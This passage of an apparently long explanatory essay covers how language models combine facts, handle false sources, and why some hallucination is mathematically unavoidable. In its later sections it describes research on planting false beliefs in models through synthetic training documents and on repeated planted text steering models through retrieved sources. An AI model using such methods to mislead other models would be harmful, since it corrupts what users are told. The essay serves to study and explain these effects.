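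The training incentives here differed from those in the experiments with Russ and Hay, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. GPT-3.5 had already learned a good deal about where Paris is. Treating City 50337 as Paris would have improved its predictions on thousands of examples at once, so each update could push it a little further that way. Connecting Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace would not make the sentence about the marriage easier to predict. Training appears to combine facts when doing so helps predict the training text, and otherwise to leave them separate. The food question also required only one new fact, the city's identity, combined with ordinary knowledge about France or Japan. Balesni and colleagues had some success with that mixture.

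The ability was unreliable even under these favorable conditions. In another task, the models learned unnamed arithmetic functions from examples of inputs and outputs. They could usually define a simple function like x + 14, and even work backward from an output to its input, but they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Real training text is much messier than 5,045 tidy examples about one city, and for most obscure subjects it contains only a few clues, scattered among documents about other things.

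### What recent models can do without writing

Models have improved a great deal at joining well-known facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that are hard to answer by association, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34% and Opus 4 got 7%. With four hops, no model did much better than chance.

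The Gemini figures are less certain, because Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he thought there was a small chance that some reasoning was hidden. The best scores also relied on filler. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Filler gives a model more computation but no more layers, so the layer-order account doesn't obviously explain why it helps.

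In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. His test question asked models to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

Small models are still surprisingly bad at combining facts, even when all the facts are in the prompt. In a part of *Physics of Language Models* from November 2026, Allen-Zhu tested base models with up to 8 billion weights on a puzzle that gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half the time,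 and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had trained on a trillion tokens or more and did well on standard tests. Allen-Zhu recommends putting examples of reasoning into the training text early instead of saving them for post-training.

### Writing out the steps

The most dependable remedy is to let the model write out the intermediate fact before it answers. Once "Stevie Wonder" is in the text, the model can process the name from the lowest layer up, like any other name in a prompt, and use all its layers to look up his mother. It no longer matters where the model stores each fact, or whether it can use its internal representation of the first answer to look up the second. Models that reason before answering do this routinely and would have little trouble with most of the questions in this section.

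Writing out intermediate steps is less useful for reversed facts, because there may be no intermediate step to write. A model can list candidates and check each one in the direction it knows. This works when there are few candidates, such as the kings of Nepal, but less well when there are many, as when the model is given a woman's name and asked whose mother she is. Sometimes the documents contain a usable intermediate step, such as the verse numbers in the Bible. GPT-4 could find the verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

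Reasoning can also fail when there are many possible paths. Wang and colleagues built a puzzle that required finding the right two linking entities among thousands of facts, and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the relevant facts in its prompt. It scored 37% when it answered immediately, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and 12% when it reasoned in writing, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer. Even most of its correct answers relied on invented facts or bad logic. A small model trained on the same facts until it grokked scored 99.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro predates the heavy training of models to reason, so current models would probably do better. Still, the result shows that facts learned in training can sometimes support reasoning that fails when the facts are only supplied in the prompt.

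Some researchers are trying to get the benefit of written reasoning without having the model write it out. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason internally. The method performed nearly as well as written reasoning on two-hop questions and ran faster.

A model also has to recognize that there is something to work out. A question about Stevie Wonder's mother makes the steps fairly obvious, but a long biography contains dozens of claims that the model could compare with other information it has stored, and it would need to write out a check for each one.

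### Working out the consequences in advance

Developers can instead draw the connections before training and put them into the text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest having a model rewrite important documents so that they also state facts in reverse. Zitong Yang and colleagues went further in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), starting with 265 books and articles totaling about 1.3 million tokens. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how pairs and triples of them were related. The researchers then continued training Llama 3 8B on the resulting text, about 455 million tokens.

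The researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the books and articles, without giving it the texts. Its accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%. Training on the original texts alone didn't help, and training on reworded versions raised accuracy only to about 43%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from spelling out the connections, not just from rewording.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of things a text mentions. A text that mentions 30 things has 435 pairs, and one that mentions 300 has 44,850. Yang and colleagues kept this manageable by connecting only things in the same text. Facts in separate documents can be combined in far too many ways to write out, and hardly any of the combinations would interest anyone, so a developer would have to guess which connections users will ask about.

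In deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model generates statements that a set of starting documents imply and others that contradict them. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and is trained on the most probable set of statements that are consistent with one another. In tests that included reversed facts, this improved accuracy by between 3% and 26% when the starting documents were known to be true. Without any trusted documents, accuracy at judging claims still improved by 12% on one test. That version relies only on the model's own estimates, so if the model assigns a high probability to a false statement, it may be trained on the consequences of that statement as well.

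## How models handle false and conflicting sources

A model that stored and combined everything in its training text perfectly would still make false statements, because some of that text is false. The web contains superstitions, novels, propaganda and honest mistakes as well as reference works. Training penalizes a model for failing to predict the next words of a conspiracy theory, just as it does for an encyclopedia.

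Suppose 60% of the documents that discuss what happens if you smash a mirror say you get seven years of bad luck. A perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 60%. If the program that writes the text always picks the most likely continuation, the user gets the superstition every time.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the model's training text, which in practice means one that people often write. It contrasts these with ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer mistakes of that kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

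TruthfulQA tests models on 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, scored 94%. With the standard prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful than smaller ones.

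| Weights in GPT-3 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The share of answers that were both true and informative didn't fall as the models got larger, although people usually cite the truthfulness scores, which did. The small models scored well on truthfulness partly because their answers contained so little information. When asked about breaking a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that it brings seven years of bad luck.

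The way Lin and colleagues chose questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. They selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on that model and dropping those it consistently got right. On the other 380, it scored slightly better than the model with 6.7 billion weights. Still, they had good evidence that imitation was part of the problem. Larger models were also less truthful in another family, which they hadn't used to choose questions. And when they changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

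The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including some fine-tuned on human preferences or connected to a search engine. These did better, and among the largest models, truthfulness rose with size again. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, scored about 85% when given retrieved documents.

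A high score on TruthfulQA also means less than it once did. The questions have been public for years, and developers can train on them by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) disclosed that this happened to its model because the team's software selected data by label, and the only published version of TruthfulQA wasn't labeled as a test. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. Many of the questions also rest on a false assumption, so a model can do well just by denying what it is asked about. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues from truthfulness tests by having a model write false answers that contain denials but still assert a myth.

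### Scattered errors and shared ones

Models do often give the right answer when their training text disagrees with itself, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a question that half the documents answer correctly. If the wrong answers take N different forms, equally often, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text assigns

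P(right answer) = 0.5 and P(each wrong answer) = 0.5 / N

If half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones, the right answer is ten times as likely as any wrong one. This helps with typing errors and bad guesses, which tend to vary, but not with myths, because people who wrongly believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck all make the same mistake.

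To reject a popular myth, a model needs to give some documents more weight than others. Researchers have studied three ways this could happen without anyone marking which statements are true.

### Recognizing truthful writers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests that a model learns to recognize kinds of writer. The BBC and the *New York Times* write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts, so a model can predict both better by grouping them. The paper uses the word "persona" for what the members of such a group have in common. If a prompt resembles the writing of generally truthful sources, the model continues it as those sources would, perhaps even on a topic it has never seen them discuss.

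To look for personas, researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A simple classifier that saw only Alpaca's internal state after it had read the question predicted whether its answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully, so always predicting a false answer would have been right about 61% of the time.

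The fine-tuning results are more convincing. After training on true answers to four-fifths of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of the remaining ones truthfully, up from 39%. Training on false answers instead reduced its score to 10%. The questions were about unrelated subjects, so the model couldn't have learned the answer to one from another. About 160 training questions worked as well as 650, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. But some of the gain may come from the model learning that "no" is a safe answer in this test. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered it by more than 20.

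An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows when personas can form. They trained a small model on equations in an invented arithmetic, each labeled with its author. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, so a truthful author might write that 3 and 2 make 5, and an untruthful one that they make 1. They then tested the model on an author who had been truthful about three operations but had never used the fourth. If the training data included other authors who were truthful about everything, the model gave this author true answers on the fourth operation too. If each of the other authors was right about a different set of operations, it gave false answers. So for a truthful persona to form, the training data needed the same authors to be right about many operations, as well as true examples of every operation.

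The researchers could usually read both the true and false answers from the model's internal state, whoever the author was. The small model seemed to work out both answers and then pick the one that suited the author. If large models do the same, this could explain why a little fine-tuning can make them much more truthful, since it would only have to change which answer they pick.

This mechanism can fail because style is easy to copy. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that developers usually train models on documents without labeling their sources, so models must tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of the writing. A model may therefore treat a propaganda site as more reliable if the site imitates a news agency well.

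### Learning more from useful sources

A model might also learn to absorb more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training examples defined an alias, and each definition began with one of two tags, also a random string. Other examples were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). The answers always agreed with the definitions that had the first tag and contradicted those that had the second.

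In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but on no questions about them, so nothing in this stage indicated which tag was reliable. Afterward, the model still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from text with each tag, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

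When the tags were correct only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a definition tagged as reliable that contradicted the training questions than on one tagged as unreliable that agreed with them. A model can therefore learn an error from a usually reliable source even when other training text contradicts that error.

The researchers aren't sure why this happens. The first stage may leave the weights in a state where an update on a reliably tagged definition also improves the answers to questions about that alias. The researchers found some evidence of this when they compared the updates directly. The effect was small, and in the main experiment it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, though a weak version also appeared in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a toy task with numbers. On one type of question, the model learned more from definitions with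 a completely new tag than from those with the reliable one, which nobody has explained. The researchers also haven't shown the effect with ordinary web text, where no tag is so consistent.

Developers could make such learning easier by labeling each document with its source. In the experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li described earlier, labeling the useful text protected much of a model's capacity from junk. The label was a single token, like adding "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and the training did not identify it as a sign of good text. When the useful facts appeared 300 times instead of 100, the label made up for the junk entirely.

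However, the junk in this experiment consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, not falsehoods. Each person came up so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The useful text was worth memorizing because it was repeated, and when the researchers used highly repetitive junk instead, it did no harm even without labels. By that standard, a website that repeated the same falsehoods every day would also be worth memorizing. The experiment therefore shows that a label can direct a model's capacity toward text that is worth memorizing, but not that it can direct it toward text that is true.

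*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested labels on real web text by adding each page's address to the start of the document. The model needed less data to reach the same performance. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked, which suggests that labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together. A model also needs this information to build up a record for each source.

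### Directions for truth

If models distinguish reliable from unreliable text, their internal state should show some sign of it. That state is a long list of numbers, and researchers have looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones. They call this a truth direction, and a classifier that uses one is a probe.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found such directions without telling their method which statements were true. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and gave a model each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". They subtracted the average state for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves wouldn't matter. Then they searched for a direction that turned the two states into probabilities of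 being true, p⁺ and p⁻, while keeping this penalty as small as possible:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, since exactly one of the answers is right. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both 50%. Truth satisfies these conditions, and the researchers expected that few other things a model represents would.

Across ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The probes sort answers into two groups but don't identify which group is true, so the reported accuracy is for whichever labeling scored higher. In one test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%, so the model still represented the right answers while it was giving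 wrong ones. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) instead used statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Changing the internal state along a truth direction also affected what the 13-billion-weight model wrote when it judged translations. For false translations, the change moved its verdict 85% of the way to the one it normally gave for true ones, and the reverse change had an even larger effect.

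Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to test whether the truth probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the likely sentence false. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on sentences like these, while the truth probes did well if their training included negations.

Probes could also be relying on the wording of the sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone is almost useless for telling true from false in most of Marks and Tegmark's data. But in the same paper, a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one number is smaller. It was right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-weight model and 55% of the time in the larger model. Accuracy of 7% is far below chance, so the probe in the smaller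 model had found a consistent signal, but not truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on a model's early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is negated, and that a more general signal appears only in later layers. Truth directions seem to exist in capable models, but a probe can easily find a different direction instead.

It is much harder to rule out that the probes detect what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't rule this out, because they used only uncontroversial statements, for which belief and truth agree. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) partly addresses the problem by examining falsehoods that people accepted in past eras. The direction that separated these from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction, so the model doesn't simply treat anything people have believed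 as true. But modern text rejects these old beliefs, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell truth from what people believe now.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it can. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that truth directions arise because false statements tend to occur together. If a document has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model can predict its next claim better by expecting another falsehood. The researchers trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both right or both random. If a share ρ of the pairs is right and there are many possible answers, working out which kind of pair it is reading lowers a model's average penalty on the second fact by

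−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether a pair is right is 0.69 nats when half the pairs are right and 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models developed a truth direction, though only long after they had memorized the facts. Similarly, the probability Llama 3 8B gave to the right answer fell by a factor of about 4.5 when a statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones.

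In these experiments, the answer counted as correct was the one that appeared most often in training. A model can develop a truth direction of this kind by learning what most documents agree on and detecting when a document departs from it. Such a direction helps identify fringe claims but not mistakes that most documents share.

### Outdated facts and planted ones

Some text was true when it was written but is now out of date. Suppose a football club had the same manager for ten years and replaced her six months before a model's training text ends. If journalists write about the club at a steady rate, about twenty times as many documents name the old manager as the new one. The old documents aren't unreliable, so judging sources doesn't help. The model has to learn when each document was written and give the latest ones more weight, which is difficult if pages have no dates. It can't learn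 about a change that happened after its training text ends.

People can also write false text specifically for models to learn from. The nearest controlled evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact. Truth probes then tended to classify the plausible claims as true. When every document began with a notice that it was fake and meant to make models believe something false, the effect shrank only for egregious claims. Explicit instructions to merely pretend that the claims were true also made no difference for the plausible ones.

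This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that warning labels will protect models, and it seems to conflict with the results on tags. The results probably differ because other training examples showed that definitions with the bad tag were useless for answering questions, whereas nothing else in training contradicted the fake documents. Even when a fake document carries a notice, learning its claim helps a model predict the rest of the document.

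The experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same thing. The researchers controlled the training data, while a propagandist's pages would be a tiny part of a web-sized collection. Those pages would probably have the most influence on subjects that few other pages cover.

Planted text can also reach a model through its prompt, when a search engine finds it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse this preference. The false report of the death of Moshe Yatom, the fictional Israeli psychiatrist, also spread through repetition by several outlets. Asking a model to first consider whether its documents are trustworthy may not help much.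 In *ConflictScore*, this raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA from 85.03 to 85.19.

### When the reliable sources are wrong

Some falsehoods are harder for a model to reject than the popular myths in TruthfulQA, because reliable sources contradict those myths. A model that has learned to favor encyclopedias over horoscopes can reject the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even if its training text contains more horoscopes.

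If someone had instead trained a model on everything published up to 1930, every mechanism described here would have favored the wrong answer about whether continents move. Alfred Wegener had already argued that they do, but most geologists disagreed. Those geologists wrote like careful scientists and were right about most other things, and labeling their papers with the name of a leading journal would have given the papers more influence on the model. A truth probe would probably also have classified the geologists' view as true, since researchers would have trained it on statements that nobody disputed at the time.

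The same thing can happen with small facts. If a respected biographical dictionary misprints a soldier's year of birth and every later book copies it, many good sources in the model's training text will give the wrong year, and none will give the right one. The model could be highly confident in the wrong year and would give it however a user worded the question. Someone would have to check the parish register to find the mistake.

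## Whether some false output is mathematically unavoidable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model trained only on true statements would still make false ones if it predicted its training text well. Other researchers have proved related results by quite different methods, and journalists have cited some of these as proof that nobody can stop hallucinations. Unlike LeCun's formula, the theorems don't depend on a model writing one token at a time. But they all make assumptions, some of which fail for a model that can answer "I don't know".

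### Facts that no pattern can supply

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Their example is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Birth dates are also arbitrary. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 isn't arbitrary, because a model that has learned how to compare numbers can work it out without having seen it stated.

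The assumed setting is simple and mostly favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world never changes, and the model writes freely instead of answering questions. The setting also has far more plausible false statements than true ones, and the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true.

The model also has to be calibrated, in the unusual sense that statements it makes at a given rate should appear, on average, at the same rate in real text. For example, if it makes each of a group of statements once in a million documents, those statements should on average appear once in a million real documents. Training pushes a base model toward this calibration because matching the frequencies of real text lowers its penalty.

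Applying the theorem requires an estimate of how much real text states facts that are missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the number of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in a collection of documents. If 200 out of 1,000 documents state singletons, a document picked at random has a 20% chance of stating a fact that none of the others state. A new document is in much the same position, so it too has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing share is therefore the number of singletons divided by the number of documents.

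The rest of the argument is short. If 20% of real text states facts that the model hasn't seen, a calibrated model has to devote about 20% of its own output to unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false. So about 20% of its output will be false. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts some corrections, where n is the number of documents:

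hallucination rate ≥ singletons / n − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7 / √n

The last correction is less than one percentage point once there are a million documents. The correction before it is tiny for sandwiches, because false statements about what Wilkins ate for lunch far outnumber true ones. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so for birthdays that correction is 300/364, or 0.82. The 2023 theorem therefore guarantees hardly anything about birthdays, although people often use them to explain it.

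The number of singletons is only an estimate of how many other facts are missing from the training data. A model with a perfect memory could repeat every singleton correctly and still be subject to the bound. Real models also forget facts they have seen once, as Chang and colleagues found, so they can make many more errors than the theorem requires.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody could raise the bound much without further assumptions. They described a simple program that memorizes its training data. It makes up an unseen statement with a probability equal to the share of singletons, and otherwise repeats a memorized fact. The program would be a poor language model, but it is calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of singletons.

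Collecting more text may not reduce that share, because in many kinds of data a roughly constant proportion of items appear only once, however large the collection. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which can leave only one copy of a fact that had appeared several times.

The theory suggests which errors should be avoidable. References to books and articles are arbitrary, but most appear in several places, such as other papers and the author's own website. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, although the models of 2023 often did. They suspected other causes, such as limited capacity, and thought better training might fix the problem. In the Stanford study mentioned earlier, the newest models hardly ever invented references, which fits this prediction, though search may also have helped.

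### Writing is at least as hard as judging

In 2025, Kalai and Vempala extended the theorem with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. They compared writing true statements with recognizing them, which seems easier.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The test-taker has to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper sets this threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. It then proves that

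err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a text the model writes contains an error |
| err_iiv | The share of statements the model labels wrongly in the "Is-It-Valid" test |
| \|V\| | The number of valid texts, which include "I don't know" |
| \|E\| | The number of plausible texts that contain an error |
| δ | The difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that it rates above the threshold |

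The proof has two cases, one for each way of failing the test. In the first, the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2\|E\|) of the test, but the model accepts only statements that it writes with a probability of more than 1/\|E\|. So each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors.

Now suppose the model rejects some true statements, which together make up 20% of real text and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's own output must also consist of statements it rates below the threshold. Each true statement among these has a probability of at most 1/\|E\|, so together they make up at most \|V\|/\|E\| of the output, which is a small share. Nearly all of that 20% must therefore be false, which is again twice the share of test errors.

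The paper also explains why δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all of their probabilities by the same factor would reduce its training penalty. Training finds simple improvements like this, so a well-trained model should gain little from further rescaling. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than calibration at every level of confidence, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

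The inequality covers errors caused by a badly designed model as well as by missing facts, because whatever makes statements hard to judge also causes errors in writing. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, the model can't avoid being wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid these errors.

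### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text.

The model has no information about those birthdays, so on average it can do no better on them in the Is-It-Valid test than tossing a coin. Its error rate on the whole test is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". This gives

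err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.195 − δ

If δ is zero, the model will answer at least 195 of every 1,000 questions with a wrong birthday. This is close to the best possible bound, because a model that knew all the other birthdays and guessed the missing 200 would get about 199 wrong. If δ is 0.05, the bound falls to 145.

The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the text covered 1,000 people, of whom 200 appeared once and 800 appeared twice, there would be 1,800 statements, and only 11% of them would be singletons. The calculation also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Someone researching their family history will ask about obscure people far more often, so the error rate will be higher.

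The theorem guarantees nothing for a sample of only 1,000 statements. To allow for bad luck in a sample of N statements, it subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln N) / √N from the minimum error rate. This is 2.4 when N is 1,000, and an error rate can't exceed 1. When N is 100 million, it is only 0.015, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a model with a δ of zero.

### Testing the prediction

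Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether more singletons lead to more hallucinations. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. These models could easily produce a false combination, such as *Dune: Part Two* with Christopher Nolan as its director.

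Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons from almost none to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated. The hallucination rate rose with it, roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because the models with more singletons were also worse calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. The exact relationship varied so much between types of model that they tested only its direction.

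They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer biographies were singletons. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these experiments as support for the theory. The experiments do support it, but only for small models and simple facts. Testing the theory on a leading model would require counting how often each fact appears in the training text and evaluating the model before post-training, since the theorem doesn't apply afterward.

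Miao and Kearns also tried making their models less calibrated on purpose. In one experiment, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each near the end of fine-tuning. The smallest T5 model then hallucinated about 40% less often, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model more confident about some facts, so it wrote those facts more often and made things up less often.

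Repeating biographies at the start of fine-tuning reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucinations by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased hallucinations. A model might also output the repeated facts when users haven't asked about them. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could reduce some errors by keeping useful duplicates in their training data.

### Questions chosen to defeat a model

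Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, with a completely different proof. They treat a language model as a computer program that gives one answer to every possible question, and define hallucination as any difference between the model's answers and the correct ones. They show that for any such model, there is a set of correct answers that it fails to match.

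The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the questions, and write each model's answers in a row. Then choose a "correct" answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second question that differs from the second model's, and so on. Here is a small example in which all the answers are numbers and each correct answer is one more than the answer in bold:

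| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Retraining doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training. To make each model wrong infinitely often, one can set the correct answer to the nth question to differ from the answers of the first n models. The tenth model will then be wrong about the tenth question and every question after it.

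The argument works for any computable model, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. It doesn't show that the models are wrong about anything a person would ask, such as the capital of France. It also doesn't show how often they are wrong, because an infinite set of questions can make up a tiny share of the questions people ask. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that failed on every question of more than 20 words would fail on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one in a million of the questions people ask would be that long.

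Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They showed that with enough accurate training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result because the model can still make infinitely many errors.

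The proof by Suzuki and colleagues is no more practical than the one it answers. It uses a program that memorizes every question in the training data along with its answer, and returns a blank for anything else. The program works only if the training data includes nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters. They also showed that, without assumptions about how language works, no other method would need much less data. Real models need far less because language and the world have patterns. So when a model makes a factual error, the cause is its data or its training, not the diagonal argument.

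One of Xu and colleagues' more concrete examples is the task of listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are more than a trillion such strings of length 40, so neither a model nor a person could write them all in a reasonable time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds problems that no program can solve in every case, such as determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. It shows that any program that tries to answer these problems will fail on infinitely many inputs.

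The same paper argues that a model of limited size can't store unlimited facts. For example, 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. A model with only 900 bits of storage can represent at most 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so if it answers every question, it will almost certainly get at least one wrong.

In all of these cases, the model could avoid a false statement by admitting that it can't answer. OpenAI treats "I don't know" as a valid response when someone asks a model to break a code that is too hard for it. Suzuki and colleagues make a similar point about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets. A model can say that mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis from the usual axioms.

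Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they point out that once a model answers a question outside its training data, they can construct a set of correct answers that makes its answer wrong. They also say that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database. The theorem therefore leaves out many of the assistants people use today.

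### The price of saying only valid things

A system can easily avoid errors by saying very little, so we also need to know how much a model has to leave out to avoid them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this as a game. An opponent secretly chooses one set of strings from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its members one at a time. The player has to keep producing new members of the same set, and wins if it eventually stops making mistakes. The set can stand for all the true statements about a subject. The player sees only true examples and is never told when it has said something false.

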